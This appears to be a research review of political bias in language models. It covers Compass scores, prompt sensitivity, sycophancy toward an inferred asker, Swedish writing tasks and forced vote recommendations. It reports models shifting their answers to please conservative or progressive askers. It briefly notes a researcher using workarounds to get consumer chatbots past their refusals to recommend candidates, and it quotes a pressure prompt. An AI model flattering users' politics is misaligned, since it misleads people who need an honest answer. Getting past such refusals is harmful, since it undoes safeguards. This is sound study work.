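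The revised version also lists the models' positions on particular issues, which match their scores loosely at best. Claude had the most left-leaning score, +27.6, but opposed a $25 minimum wage and a halfway house in the neighbourhood. GPT, at +24.5, supported both. DeepSeek opposed a carbon tax despite scoring +21.6. All eight models, including Grok, took roughly the same position on two other issues. They would let speakers with extreme views give a talk, and they leaned against teaching gender theory in elementary schools.

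### A model with two positions

In July 2026 Unslop.run, a small laboratory that builds tools for detecting AI-written text, gave the Compass to 16 leading models. Antipov (2026), *Левые, либертарианцы, противники евгеники* ("Leftists, libertarians, opponents of eugenics"), describes the experiment, which its author warned was not fully rigorous. Each model took the test 30 times as written and 30 times with the statements reversed. For example, "the rich are too highly taxed" became a claim that their taxes are not high enough. Fifteen models stayed well inside the libertarian-left quadrant, and their scores varied by only 0.2 to 1.2 points between runs.

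Grok 4.5 was the exception. In about half its runs, it favoured free markets and agreed that the rich pay too much tax. In the other half, it took the opposite view and landed on the left, like the other models. Its answers were consistent within each run, so its average economic score, slightly left of centre, describes neither group of runs.

Similar averages can also hide different patterns of answers. *Evaluating political bias in LLMs*, by the evaluation software company Promptfoo, used a scale on which 0.5 is the centre and higher numbers are further left. Claude Opus 4 averaged 0.646 and Grok 0.655, but Grok's average came from a mix of extreme answers from both sides. This doesn't seem to hold for every version of Grok or every test. In the Compass runs by Sakhawat's team, Grok 4's economic score stayed near −0.4, with a standard deviation of 0.4.

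### From the same quadrant to the same politics

Chance does not explain why 25 of 26 models, or 15 of 16, land in the same quadrant out of four. These results are good evidence that most models lie in the same direction from the Compass's zero point, but weaker evidence that they lie close together, because a quadrant covers a quarter of the map and its opposite corners are 14 points apart.

In the results from Sakhawat and colleagues, IBM's Granite 3.3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro are both in the libertarian-left quadrant but 8 points apart. Granite is only 2 points from Command R, which is in a different quadrant. Models from one developer can also be far apart. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, notes that GPT-5.6 was the furthest left model on a running Compass tracker, while GPT-4o was among the most moderate.

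The models' quadrant also can't show whether they lean away from the public, since neither Rozado's 2024 study nor the experiments by Sakhawat's team and Unslop.run included a sample of people taking the test. Models at −3.7 on the economic axis would be close to ordinary opinion in a country where the public averaged −3, but far to the left of it in a country where the public averaged +1.

Many people may land on the same side of zero as the models. According to Tracking AI's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the Compass's statements have not changed for decades. This makes results easier to compare over time, but it also means the test retains statements on which opinion in many countries has since moved. All 16 models in the Unslop.run experiment rejected racial superiority and eugenics and accepted adoption by same-sex couples. Wherever most of the public would answer likewise, these items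 move people's and models' scores in the same direction from zero. Only a human baseline would show how much of the models' distance from zero remains after subtracting the public's.

A model could be left of the Compass's zero and still be in the middle of Swedish politics. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) reports on a study that compared six models with the positions of Sweden's parliamentary parties on 107 issues. Five usually came out near the middle of Swedish politics, while Grok deviated on migration, crime and gender. The researchers analysed texts that the models had written, many of them neutral, so the different reference point isn't the only reason the results contrast with the Compass's.

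It is also unclear how well a model's position on a test predicts its behavior on other political tasks. Sakhawat and colleagues had their 26 models rate the slant of 1,063 news articles from −3 (far left) to +3 (far right). The ratings averaged 0.26 points to the left of the reference labels, and 24 of the 26 models erred in that direction. If the models lean left, they might be expected to err the other way, by rating neutral articles as too conservative. The models' test scores did not significantly predict their errors, but with only 26 models the team could easily have missed a modest relationship. The reference labels also describe whole news outlets instead of single articles, which makes a relationship harder to detect.

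## How far do the scores depend on the way the question is put?

A model's test score depends partly on the wording of the question, the answers listed, their order and any hint about who is asking. If small changes to these can change the score by several points, some of the apparent agreement or disagreement between companies' models may come from the test itself.

### Forced answers and changed wording

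Much of the later work on this problem builds on Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues' *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024). They reviewed 12 earlier studies that had given the Political Compass to language models, ten of which had pressed the models to pick one of the four permitted answers. When they tested ten models without that pressure, four never gave a usable answer, and even the model that answered most often gave none to about a quarter of the statements. In a sample of 100 unusable replies, 63% set out arguments for both sides and only 6% were refusals. Forcing a choice therefore turned many two-sided answers into positions. One version of the instruction to pick an answer warned that the user would otherwise lose their job and their grandmother would die, but GPT-4 still hardly ever complied.

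The team then tried ten near-identical wordings on two models. Asking GPT-3.5 to "state" its opinion, instead of asking how it "perceives" each statement, moved its score from −1.5 to −3.2 on the economic axis and from −1.9 to −4.4 on the social one. A similar change moved Mistral 7B from −3.6 to −6.0 on the economic axis. In the study by Sakhawat and colleagues, the average scores of 26 models had a standard deviation of about 1.4 on that axis, so changing a verb could shift a model's score by more than models typically differ from the overall average. But both models stayed in the libertarian-left quadrant under all ten wordings.

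When the models wrote blog posts or opinion pieces about the 62 statements instead of answering multiple-choice questions, GPT-3.5 switched from agreeing to disagreeing on 19 of them and Mistral on 23. Neither switched the other way on any statement. Random variation would have produced switches in both directions, so the multiple-choice format probably made the models more likely to agree.

Larger models have been more consistent. Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, used 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics and found that models with at least 34 billion parameters were about as consistent as people across rewordings and related questions. On a scale where 0 is perfect consistency and about 0.46 is the worst possible, Llama 3 averaged 0.19 across related questions and people averaged 0.29. The comparison probably favours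 the models, because it used the probabilities behind a model's answers but only the final answers from people. A model's shift from 60% to 40% in favour therefore counts as a small change, while a person's switch from yes to no counts as the largest possible. Both people and chat models were much less consistent about euthanasia than about women's rights, so a model that is consistent on easy topics may not be on contested ones.

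Other studies found similar results. In *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026), small models sometimes changed their vote on a motion when the researchers reworded the request, but GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini rarely did. GPT-3.5 may have been steadier here than on the Compass because motions are less open to interpretation than slogans. Rewording the instruction also explained very little of the variation between the newer models that Sakhawat's team tested. Even when Khetan and Khetan put models under increasing pressure in role-play scenarios, scores moved by an average of only 0.6 points on a 200-point scale, although Grok moved 8.4 points to the right.

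### The order of the options

Reordering the answer options can affect a model's answers more than rewording the question. Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, changed one feature of a question at a time and measured how often a model gave its most common answer. On opinion questions, paraphrasing the instruction gave an average of 0.89 across four open-weight model families, while reordering the options gave 0.33. The second figure may overstate the effect of reordering, because reordering gave only 0.49 even on factual questions, including school science, where a model that knows the answer should find it in any position.

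Further evidence shows that an answer's position affects how often models choose it. *QSTN* (2025) describes earlier tests in which all nine models favoured whichever answer came last. Llama 3.1 8B chose the same answer more than 20 times as often at the end of the list as at the beginning. Larger models, such as Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro, were less affected by position.

Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, calculated how such habits affect a Compass score. They reconstructed the test's unpublished scoring by submitting 372 random sets of answers to its website. With the answers in their usual order, a model that always picked the first one would score about 4.4 points from the middle of the social axis. To cancel this effect, the team used four arrangements of each question: the original, one with the answers reversed, one with their labels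 reversed and one with both reversed. A model that follows only positions or labels has an average score of zero on both axes across the four arrangements.

The team gave the test to eight Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models in 300 combinations of wording, format and language. They divided the variance of a score into two parts:

Var(C) = E[Var(C | s)] + Var(E[C | s])

Here C is the model's coordinate and s is one way of asking. The first part is the model's uncertainty when the prompt stays the same, and the second is how much its average position moves between prompts. Making the models choose their most likely answer every time removed the first part but increased the second, so the total stayed roughly the same in the larger models. A model that gives the same answer ten times to one prompt may therefore still answer differently when the prompt changes.

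Most of the larger models still leaned libertarian-left on average, but the smallest, Gemma 3 1B, scored near zero. To check whether this was real centrism, the researchers counted how often its preferred answers to economic statements were left-wing. The share was 50%, which is what guessing would produce. It rose with model size, reaching 71% for Gemma 3 27B and going from 55% to 67% across the Qwen models. A small model near the centre may therefore have no measurable politics. Including it beside larger models makes the models look more politically diverse than they are, and several such models together would look like a group of moderates.

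Telling Gemma 3 27B to answer as a centrist mainly made it less emphatic. It chose the "strongly" options on 21% of economic statements instead of 61%, but the left-wing share of its answers fell only from 71% to 64%.

### A guess about who is asking

Chatbots tend to adjust their answers to the user's apparent views, which is called sycophancy. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) argue in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* that this affects political tests even when users say nothing about themselves, because the model infers from the questions what kind of person would ask them.

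In April 2026 they tested GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-R1. They used the Political Compass, 25 questions from the Pew Research Center's political typology quiz and 1,540 questions from Pew's polls of Americans. For each poll question, they used the Wasserstein distance to measure whether a model's answer was closer to Democrats' or Republicans' answers. All six models leaned left on all three. Their answers were closer to Democrats' on 57% to 63% of the poll questions, and on 75% to 82% of the 293 most partisan ones.

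The researchers then repeated the 500 most partisan poll questions and the two quizzes with a sentence about the asker. Adding "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question" cut the share of poll answers closer to Democrats from 70–77% to 14–43%. The equivalent sentence from a progressive Democrat raised it less, to 85–93%. On average, the models moved 0.081 towards the conservative and 0.010 towards the progressive in Wasserstein distance, which is the source of the paper's headline ratio of eight to one.

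All six models showed the asymmetry, but its size is uncertain because the smaller shift, towards the progressive, is so close to zero. That shift almost disappeared when the researchers averaged four runs per question, which would make the ratio between the two shifts enormous. Measured by the share of questions, the larger shift was 28 to 62 points and the smaller was 10 to 17 points, a ratio of roughly three to one.

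The models that started further left moved further right for the conservative (r = 0.80). Törnberg and Schimmel take this as a sign of accommodation, since a model with strong convictions should resist more. With only six models, the correlation falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The same pattern would also appear if every model took the sentence as an instruction to answer like a conservative, because models that start further left have further to move. The researchers accept that this probably explains part of the effect.

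Törnberg and Schimmel make the more ambitious claim that default scores partly reflect an attempt to please a presumably left-leaning researcher. Before answering 30 of the most partisan questions, the models had to predict which answer the asker wanted to hear. They predicted the Democrats' answer 75% of the time when told nothing about the asker, compared with 87% for the progressive and 19% for the conservative. In a separate check, 94% of the models' descriptions of the unknown asker mentioned a researcher, pollster or similar figure.

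This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the models placed the unknown asker almost exactly in the middle, at 3.9 on a scale from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative). A model that knows nothing about the asker may also assume that the asker wants to hear the answer it would give anyway.

A better test is to replace the imagined researcher with someone else. On the same 30 questions, introducing the asker as an ordinary American moved the answers 0.035 away from the Democrats', and introducing a retiree moved them 0.032, compared with 0.47 for the conservative Republican. Introducing a student made almost no difference. The ordinary American affected GPT-5 the most, but moved its answers only about a fifth of the way to those it gave the conservative. If the default lean came mainly from models tailoring their answers to suit a liberal academic, introducing a retiree should have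 changed the answers noticeably. The models' guess about who is asking probably explains only a small part of the lean.

The study is therefore consistent with the finding that models agree when they know nothing about the user, and the models even adapt in the same direction. But it undermines the idea that their answers are convictions they would express to anyone. How much they agree also depends on the asker. The six models' shares of answers closer to Democrats spanned 7 percentage points by default but 29 points for the conservative. A conservative who mentions their politics may therefore find bigger differences between companies' chatbots than someone who doesn't.

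### Questionnaires written for people

A stable score can still be a poor guide to what a model does outside the test. In *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, Song, Choi and colleagues (2025) ranked the importance of ten basic values for each of eight open-weight models in two ways. The first used a standard values questionnaire. The second used 104 real requests for advice or opinions, each with five ready-made replies that human ratings had linked to particular values. The researchers calculated how likely each model was to produce each reply.

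Two versions of the questionnaire gave similar rankings for the same model, with an average correlation of 0.74. The correlation between the questionnaires and the replies was only about 0.3. People's questionnaire scores, by contrast, helped predict which replies they identified with.

Song's team suspects that the wording of questionnaires reveals what they measure. A statement about having "a forgiving nature" is obviously about agreeableness. The models could usually identify the value or trait behind a questionnaire item but hardly ever the one behind a reply. The team then disguised the items, so that "is talkative" became a description of someone who keeps a conversation going after others have run out of things to say. After this change, the intended trait explained 24% of the variation in answers to the personality questionnaire, down from 49%. The drop on the values questionnaire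 was smaller and could have been due to chance.

This could make rival models look more alike than they are. If they all recognize that a question is about kindness and give the socially desirable answer, they will agree on the questionnaire even if they behave differently elsewhere. The study has some indirect evidence for this. When the models played people of different ages, sexes, politics and education, they agreed on how the answers should change roughly twice as often on questionnaires as in the reply test.

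The reply test is also imperfect, because it measures how likely a model is to produce someone else's text rather than what it would write freely, and because longer replies automatically get lower probabilities. Correcting for length changed some of the correlations, but the two methods still gave different results. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) cites an even weaker correlation from an earlier benchmark, in which the same model's answers to a values questionnaire and its free-text responses to situations had a median correlation of 0.04.

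### What the objections threaten

Answering habits that all the models share are the most likely to distort which way they appear to lean. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) found that reversing the order of the answer options changed average answers by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, and that answers were skewed towards later options in every group of simulated respondents. If every company's model favours later options, a survey that always lists the progressive answer last will show a progressive consensus even if none exists.

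The left lean on political tests probably doesn't come from a habit of agreeing or from the order of the answers. Törnberg and Schimmel count 36 Compass statements where agreeing is the right-wing answer and 20 where it is the left-wing one, so a habit of agreeing would push models to the right. The larger models tested by Debevc and colleagues still leaned left after the researchers balanced the order of the answers. Of the changes described here, only a stated conservative identity reliably moved frontier models to the right-wing side.

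The distance between models is vulnerable to random error, which usually makes them look further apart. If a study averages k wordings that affect each model independently, then

observed variance = true variance + error variance / k

Suppose models' true scores have a standard deviation of 1 point, and wording adds an error with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. With one wording, the measured standard deviation will be √(1 + 2.25) = 1.8. Averaging nine wordings reduces it to 1.1. This kind of error tends to make models look further apart than they are, so models that still look close together probably are close.

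Other errors can make models look more alike than they are. Random answers pull a model's average towards the centre, as Gemma 3 1B shows, and so does a preference for neutral options. In *QSTN*'s tests, 67% of models chose the middle answer significantly more often when the scale had five points, and 89% did so when it had 11. Removing unstable answers can also exaggerate agreement. In *Whose Side Are You On?*, Osman, Kutlu and colleagues (2026) asked for a model's stance on each politician's post in seven ways and excluded posts on which the answers conflicted. This reduces noise but also removes the subjects on which a model has no settled position.

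Comparisons between models and people are the most sensitive to how the question is put, because they depend on the models' exact scores. Didenko and colleagues gave 20 models choices between two defensible courses of action, and scored them on Inglehart and Welzel's two axes. Changing the role, topic, language or randomness setting largely preserved the order of the models but could move their scores by more than 20% of the scale. A finding that one model is more secular than another is therefore more reliable than a finding that it is more secular than Sweden. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) adds that earlier comparisons treated each question separately. A model could match the public's average on every question and still give a combination of answers that few people would give.

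The finding that models are less varied than people may hold up better when the question is put differently. In *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive*, Fuentes-Jofre and Candia (2026) had models from three open-weight families imitate 3,268 adults from Chile, France and Brazil and choose between the same pairs of policies those people had seen. Swapping the two policies changed between 12% and 31% of the choices. In Chile, labelling the ends of the left-right scale changed the correlation between the simulated and the real political divide from about −0.4 to +0.4. Yet in the main comparisons the imitations had at most 10.5% of the variance of the real people, and their variance stayed below the human level in all 270 repeat analyses. Each model was imitating many people, so the result doesn't show how similar the default answers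 of different companies' models are.

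## Do models lean the same way when they write, advise or pick candidates?

Three studies from 2026 used other tasks instead of questionnaires: answering questions about political controversies, drafting texts and recommending candidates. All three included a version of OpenAI's GPT and a version of xAI's Grok. GPT was the most one-sided model in one study and the most balanced in another.

### Thirty words on a political question

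*Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026) describes a *Washington Post* test that asked six models the 30 questions from the study by Hall and colleagues but limited each answer to 30 words. A reporter read the answers and noted whether each contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. The newspaper also asked every question five times, and the share of answers in each category stayed fairly stable.

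GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 70%, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*. The share was 50% for Arya, a model from the right-wing social network Gab, 43% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 40% for Grok 4.3. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave only left-leaning arguments in 7% of its answers and both sides in the other 93%.

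All six models gave purely left-leaning answers more often than purely right-leaning ones. This includes Arya, which Gab advertises as conservative, and Grok, which gave more right-leaning answers than any other model. But the models differed widely in how often they leaned left on this test. GPT's answers were purely left-leaning on 24 of the 30 questions and Gemini's on two, so the reporter must have classified their answers differently on at least 22. Few of those differences were contradictions. On *Citizens United*, the Supreme Court decision that loosened limits on corporate election spending, GPT's answer supported overturning the ruling, while Gemini and Anthropic's model set out both positions.

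Grok's place in the left-right order depends on the version or the scoring. Hall reports in *AI’s Political Architecture* that readers in his team's study rated Grok the most left-wing of the major models released by late summer 2025.

The main objection to the *Post*'s test is that 30-word answers leave little room to present a second side. A critic reran it on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, got similar results with the original instructions, and then relaxed the conditions step by step.

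| Conditions | GPT-5.5, left-leaning only | Claude Opus 4.8, left-leaning only |
|---|---|---|
| The *Post*'s published result | 80% | 43% |
| No word limit | 62% | 17% |
| No instructions about style or length | 34% | 9% |
| As above, contested questions only | 16% | 0% |

One of the removed instructions told the model not to give "the essay" a title. The critic suspects that the word "essay" encouraged one-sided argument, but the follow-up tests were too small to show whether it did. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 did the scoring. GPT-5.6 Sol matched 178 of the newspaper's 180 original classifications, so a change of judge probably doesn't explain the drop.

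The last row is more debatable because it includes only questions where at least 30% of Democrats favour the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans favour the right-leaning one. This removes 11 questions, including whether the United States should conquer territory for its resources. Most Republicans would reject that too, so it makes little sense to count a "no" as left-wing bias. But the filter also removes many of the questions on which models are most likely to agree with each other. Based on the critic's figures, GPT's answers to the discarded questions were purely left-leaning about 65% of the time. The filtered result is therefore a better guide to how models handle questions that divide the parties than to how many opinions they share.

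GPT was more one-sided than Claude in every row, though the levels varied greatly. As with the questionnaires, the order of the models seems more reliable than any single percentage.

### Essays, speeches and captions in Swedish

In *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, the Chalmers-led study that placed five of six chatbots near the middle of Swedish politics, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026) asked the chatbots to write whole texts. They combined 97 proposals from three popular Swedish voting advice questionnaires, plus ten of their own, with 77 writing tasks, including opinion pieces, speeches and Instagram captions. Every request came in three versions: one that just stated the proposal, one that called it a good idea and one that called it a bad idea. That made 24,717 requests per model and 148,302 in total.

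Gemini 2.5 Flash then scored each text from +2 (only supports the proposal) to −2 (only opposes it), with 0 for balanced texts. The researchers had prepared a sample for people to check but had not finished checking it, so the results depend on the scores of a single model, which was also scoring another Gemini model.

When the request gave no direction, at least half of GPT's texts were balanced on 77 of the 107 proposals, compared with nine for Grok. On 50 proposals, most of Grok's texts gave only supporting arguments, compared with 38 for DeepSeek and two for GPT. GPT's result may differ from its result in the *Post*'s test because of the language, the model version or the questions, but the critic's experiment suggests that the length of the answers probably contributed.

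The team measured similarity by correlation, which shows whether two models give higher support scores to the same proposals, and by average difference, which shows how far apart their scores are. Each figure below is a model's average across its comparisons with the other five.

| Model | Correlation with the others | Average difference from the others |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.82 | 0.24 |
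| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.82 | 0.24 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.81 | 0.26 |
| Mistral Large | 0.79 | 0.26 |
| GPT Chat Latest | 0.77 | 0.43 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.63 | 0.35 |

GPT's average scores were the furthest from the other models', mostly because they stayed near zero on proposals where the others leaned for or against. They still put the proposals in much the same order. Grok's scores put them in a different order, which is better evidence of different politics. For example, Grok averaged +1.22 on making health and school staff report undocumented migrants, while the other five models averaged −0.03. It also wrote more favourably about life sentences for teenagers (+1.07 against +0.36) and banning burqas and niqabs in public (+1.36 against +0.54).

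The other five models also leaned towards the burqa ban, which is odd for models that usually land on the libertarian left. Two proposals about gender suggest that these five tend to support proposals regardless of their political direction. They averaged +0.83 on introducing a third legal gender and +0.79 on repealing the Gender Recognition Act, so they tended to support both a new reform and the repeal of an existing one. Grok took the conservative side on both, with −0.46 and +1.92. No model wrote mostly opposing texts on any of the 107 proposals unless the request called for them.

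Models asked to write about a proposal apparently tend either to balance the arguments or to argue for it. The questionnaires contain proposals from both the left and the right, so this tendency alone would put a model near the middle. The finding that five models are centrist in Sweden is therefore weaker evidence about their opinions than it appears.

The comparison with the parties has a similar weakness. The questionnaires record a party's position on each proposal as −2, −1, +1 or +2, and the distance between a model and a party is

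D = Σ |bᵢ − pᵢ| / 97

where bᵢ is the model's average score on proposal i and pᵢ is the party's position. A model that scored 0 on everything would be between 1 and 2 points from every party, and closest to whichever party used the "completely" answers least. The actual distances ran from 1.45 to 1.92. The Social Democrats were nearest to all six models, practically tied with the conservative Moderates in Grok's case and with the Center Party in GPT's. None of the differences between parties was statistically significant after the team corrected for the number of comparisons.

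How a model's political lean appears also depends on the local party system. Bruinsma and colleagues note that an earlier study with a similar design found every model closer to the Democrats than to the Republicans in the United States.

Models also argued for whichever side the request took. They supported the proposal in 83% to 93% of texts when told it was a good idea, and opposed it in 97% to 99% when told it was a bad one. So a user who already has a view will get much the same help from any of the six companies' models.

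### One name on the ballot

On October 21, 2026, Convovo, a research and design studio led by Tapan Parikh of Cornell University, asked GPT-6.1 Sol and Grok 4.7 whom to vote for in 479 races for Congress and state governor. It asked three times per race and let the models search the web. The request ended with "Name one candidate. Don't hedge, waffle, or list both sides without deciding."

林 (2026), in *AI也有政黨傾向？* ("Does AI have party leanings too?"), worked out the results from Convovo's published data.

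| Answers | GPT-6.1 Sol | Grok 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| All answers | 1,437 | 1,437 |
| Refusals | 313 | 375 |
| Named a Democrat or a Republican | 1,111 | 1,038 |
| Picks for the favoured party | 1,082 Democrats (97%) | 952 Republicans (92%) |

The percentages leave out refusals and other candidates. As a share of all answers, GPT recommended Democrats 75% of the time and Grok recommended Republicans 66% of the time. The IBTimes UK headline *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* (2026) therefore overstates the result, although the two models differ sharply by either measure.

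Local opinion didn't seem to matter much. According to Bot Mutiny's *Study* (2026), a summary of TechCrunch's report on the research, GPT picked the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts. Grok picked the Republican in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic ones. The two models agreed less than 10% of the time, which is about what their party preferences would produce with no attention to the individual race:

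0.974 × 0.083 + 0.026 × 0.917 ≈ 0.10

The low agreement is therefore the same finding as the 97% and 92%, not additional evidence of disagreement about the candidates. The one exception Parikh noticed was that Grok was more likely to recommend the Democrat when the Republican faced a scandal, such as a sexual harassment claim.

Models don't always split when forced to choose. In *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, models voted on real motions, and the leading ones were consistently left-leaning or centrist, with negative attitudes towards right-conservative parties. Convovo tested only two models, and one was Grok, which other studies had already found to be unusual, so its result can't show how far models from a wider group of companies would split.

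OpenAI replied that Convovo had used the interface for software developers, with a prompt that demanded a recommendation, and that this is not what people experience in ChatGPT. Convovo's results partly support the reply, because both companies' consumer apps refused the same request. Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) also partly supports it. In this preliminary audit, 160 Americans questioned ChatGPT from their own accounts just before the midterms, and two AI judges found an outright recommendation in only two of 576 answers to questions about voting.

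But Parikh later used simple workarounds to get the consumer apps to answer, and their picks largely matched his earlier results. The reply is a good argument that few ChatGPT users will be told to vote for a Democrat, but it doesn't show that the underlying model has no preference. A preference could also affect answers to milder questions, such as which election issues matter most.

The audit found a smaller effect of that milder kind. When ChatGPT's memory of past conversations was on, its answers moved towards the participant's own party by 0.10 standard deviations, or roughly a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale. Democrats and Republicans therefore got slightly different slants from the same product.

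### Where the models looked

GPT and Grok also drew on different sources. Grok's search results included a Christian conservative voter guide in 39% of answers, the website of the conservative group Turning Point Action in 23% and posts on X in 41%. They also included nonpartisan sites such as Ballotpedia. GPT relied heavily on Wikipedia, the Associated Press, Axios and Reddit. GPT tended to look up candidates' positions on healthcare and abortion, while Grok looked up their positions on immigration, taxes, crime and energy. GPT sometimes searched only for the Democrat.

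Parikh tested whether the searches caused the split by turning them off for 30 races and giving the models the candidates' names. GPT still picked 24 Democrats and one Republican, and declined to choose in the other five races. Grok declined in 27 races and picked the Democrat in the other three. Parikh concluded that GPT's preference is in its weights, the parameters set by training, while Grok's depends on what it searches for.

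The conclusion about GPT is well supported, since its preference barely changed without the web. The conclusion about Grok is less certain because it mostly stopped answering without search, and its three picks are too few to reveal a preference. In a later run without search, which covered all 479 races and listed names and parties, Grok refused on all three attempts in 441 races, while GPT did so in 43. Grok may have needed search results before it would answer. It had also chosen its own search terms, so the partisan sources could be a result of its lean as well as a cause. Each request to Grok also included about 1,240 extra tokens (words or pieces of words) that Convovo hadn't written and couldn't read. If those were instructions from xAI, the study compared two complete systems and can't attribute the difference to training or search alone.

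In Japan, search seems to have made rival models more alike. Stanford FSI's *Voters Increasingly Use AI as Political Advisor* (2026) describes an experiment by Hall and Sho Miyazaki in the week before the country's February 2026 election. They invented 36,300 voters with views on up to 12 policy issues and asked five models from OpenAI, Google and xAI to recommend a party for each. For voters with left-leaning views, all five models overwhelmingly recommended the Japanese Communist Party, even though other parties held broadly similar positions. For voters with no stated policy views, three of the five often recommended the conservative Liberal Democratic Party.

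Hall and Miyazaki traced the Communist recommendations to the sources the models cited. The party's newspaper, *Akahata*, is free to read online, while Japan's major news organizations block AI companies' software from their sites. Letting models search X increased the left-leaning recommendations, though the researchers had expected the opposite based on American experience.

These recommendations show how models from rival companies can give the same advice because they can reach the same websites. They don't show that the models favour communism, since the models were advising voters with stated views rather than giving default answers.

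### A shared rule or a shared opinion?

GPT and Grok both declined to choose in their consumer apps but behaved almost oppositely through the developer interface. The invented example below shows how this can happen. Each model has a lean from −10 (left) to +10 (right) and takes a side voluntarily only if the size of its lean exceeds some threshold.

| Model | Lean | Threshold | Balance allowed | Forced to choose |
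|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −2 | 5 | Both sides | Left |
| B | +2 | 5 | Both sides | Right |
| C | −2 | 1 | Left | Left |

Models A and B look the same when they can give balanced answers, but they disagree every time they are forced to choose. Models A and C lean the same way but look different when balance is allowed. Gemini and GPT in the *Post*'s test may be like A and C. The *Post* didn't force Gemini to choose, but an older Gemini model leaned left, as GPT did, when Törnberg and Schimmel gave it multiple-choice questions.

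A forced choice also doesn't show how strongly a model leans. A model at −2 and one at −9 would both pick the left-wing option every time. GPT's 97% and Grok's 92% therefore measure how consistently each model favours a party. Even a weak preference could produce either figure if nothing else about the race influenced the answer.

In statements to the *Post*, OpenAI said ChatGPT is built to be objective by default, Google said Gemini favours no ideology, and Anthropic said it trains Claude to treat different viewpoints equally. Moa Johansson, a researcher on the Swedish study, said in Chalmers University of Technology's announcement that most of the companies seem to aim for neutral, inoffensive texts, with Grok as the exception. An executive order signed by President Trump adds political pressure by calling for AI models to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools".

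When Hall's team simply told models to take a neutral stance, readers found the answers less biased and better, Stanford GSB reports. If every company built in such an instruction, their models' written answers could differ less without changing what the models would choose under pressure.

Similarity between models is less worrying for users if every model presents several positions. If two models both argue only for abolishing the death penalty, users of either one miss the case for keeping it. Two models that both explain the dispute may be just as similar to each other, but each answer covers more of the disagreement between people.

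An answer that presents both sides can still favor one of them. The critic of the *Post*'s test had AI judges score the answers to contested questions a second time, looking for any preference between the sides. Claude had presented both sides in all of its answers, but 29% of them showed some preference for the left. For GPT, 81% of the answers had presented both sides, and 73% showed such a preference. Most of these preferences were mild, so a count of one-sided answers would miss them and a forced choice would exaggerate them.

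Some measures can't separate neutrality from a weak lean at all. Peng, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Partisan Leaning*, put questions about abortion, immigration and other divisive topics from American opinion surveys to 43 models released in 2023 and 2024. They classified each answer as Democratic, Republican or neutral and calculated

score = [(N_Dem − N_Rep) / N] × (1 − H / log₂3)

The first part is the balance between the parties' answers. H is the entropy, which is 0 if the model always gives the same kind of answer and log₂3, about 1.58, if it gives all three kinds equally often. Mixed answers therefore lower a model's score. A model that gave 60% Democratic and 40% neutral answers would score 0.6 × (1 − 0.97/1.58) = 0.23, the same as the average for the 41 models with usable results.

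The team called 19 of those models centre-left, 12 centre-right and ten left-leaning. None scored low enough to count as right-leaning. But the centre-left group included any model scoring exactly 0, which is what a model would get for answering "neutral" every time. Scores ranged from −0.39 to 1.00. Google's Gemma 2 27B had the lowest score, while its Gemini 1.5 Pro had one of the three highest, at 0.80. At least in that generation, it was hard to predict how a model would answer from which company made it.

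Even under a sincere policy of balance, someone has to decide which questions have two reasonable sides. Ceren Budak of the University of Michigan, who studies technology and political polarization, told the *Post* that neutrality is only one of the values people care about, and that she worries more about answers that could harm vulnerable groups. Other scholars object that a middle position is still a position and tends to benefit the stronger side. In the *Post*'s test, Gemini gave both sides even on conquering other countries for their resources, and suggested that expansion could strengthen the American economy. None of the other five models offered an argument for conquest.

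## How do models compare with whole countries on value surveys?

A model with centrist views by Swedish standards can still be well to the left of American voters. International value surveys allow a wider comparison because people in about a hundred countries have answered the same questions. On these surveys, most models lean towards secular and individualistic values. It is much less clear whether the models also have nearly the same values as each other. The largest study claims that they do, but some of its own figures are evidence against this.

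### Two axes and ten values

Inglehart and Welzel used only ten questions from the World Values Survey to place a country on their map. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026) lists the answers that count towards each axis. A country moves towards the survival end when more of its people put security before self-expression, describe themselves as not very happy, think homosexuality is never justifiable, would not sign a petition and are careful about trusting others. It moves towards the traditional end when more people say God is very important in their lives, value obedience and faith over independence, and think abortion is never justifiable. National pride and respect for authority also count as traditional.

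According to the World Values Survey Association's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023), populations tend to become more secular and self-expressive as they grow richer, better educated and longer-lived. The association calls this an "emancipatory moral progression", so it regards some parts of the map as better than others. A model that scores beyond the richest countries is further in the direction that countries have been moving.

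The two axes capture more than 70% of the variation between countries on the ten questions. Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2024) calculated in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* that the axes capture only 39% of the variation between individuals. Two people or two models at the same point on the map can therefore disagree about a lot.

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values is more detailed. It sorts values by the goal behind them.

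| Broad aim | Basic values |
|---|---|
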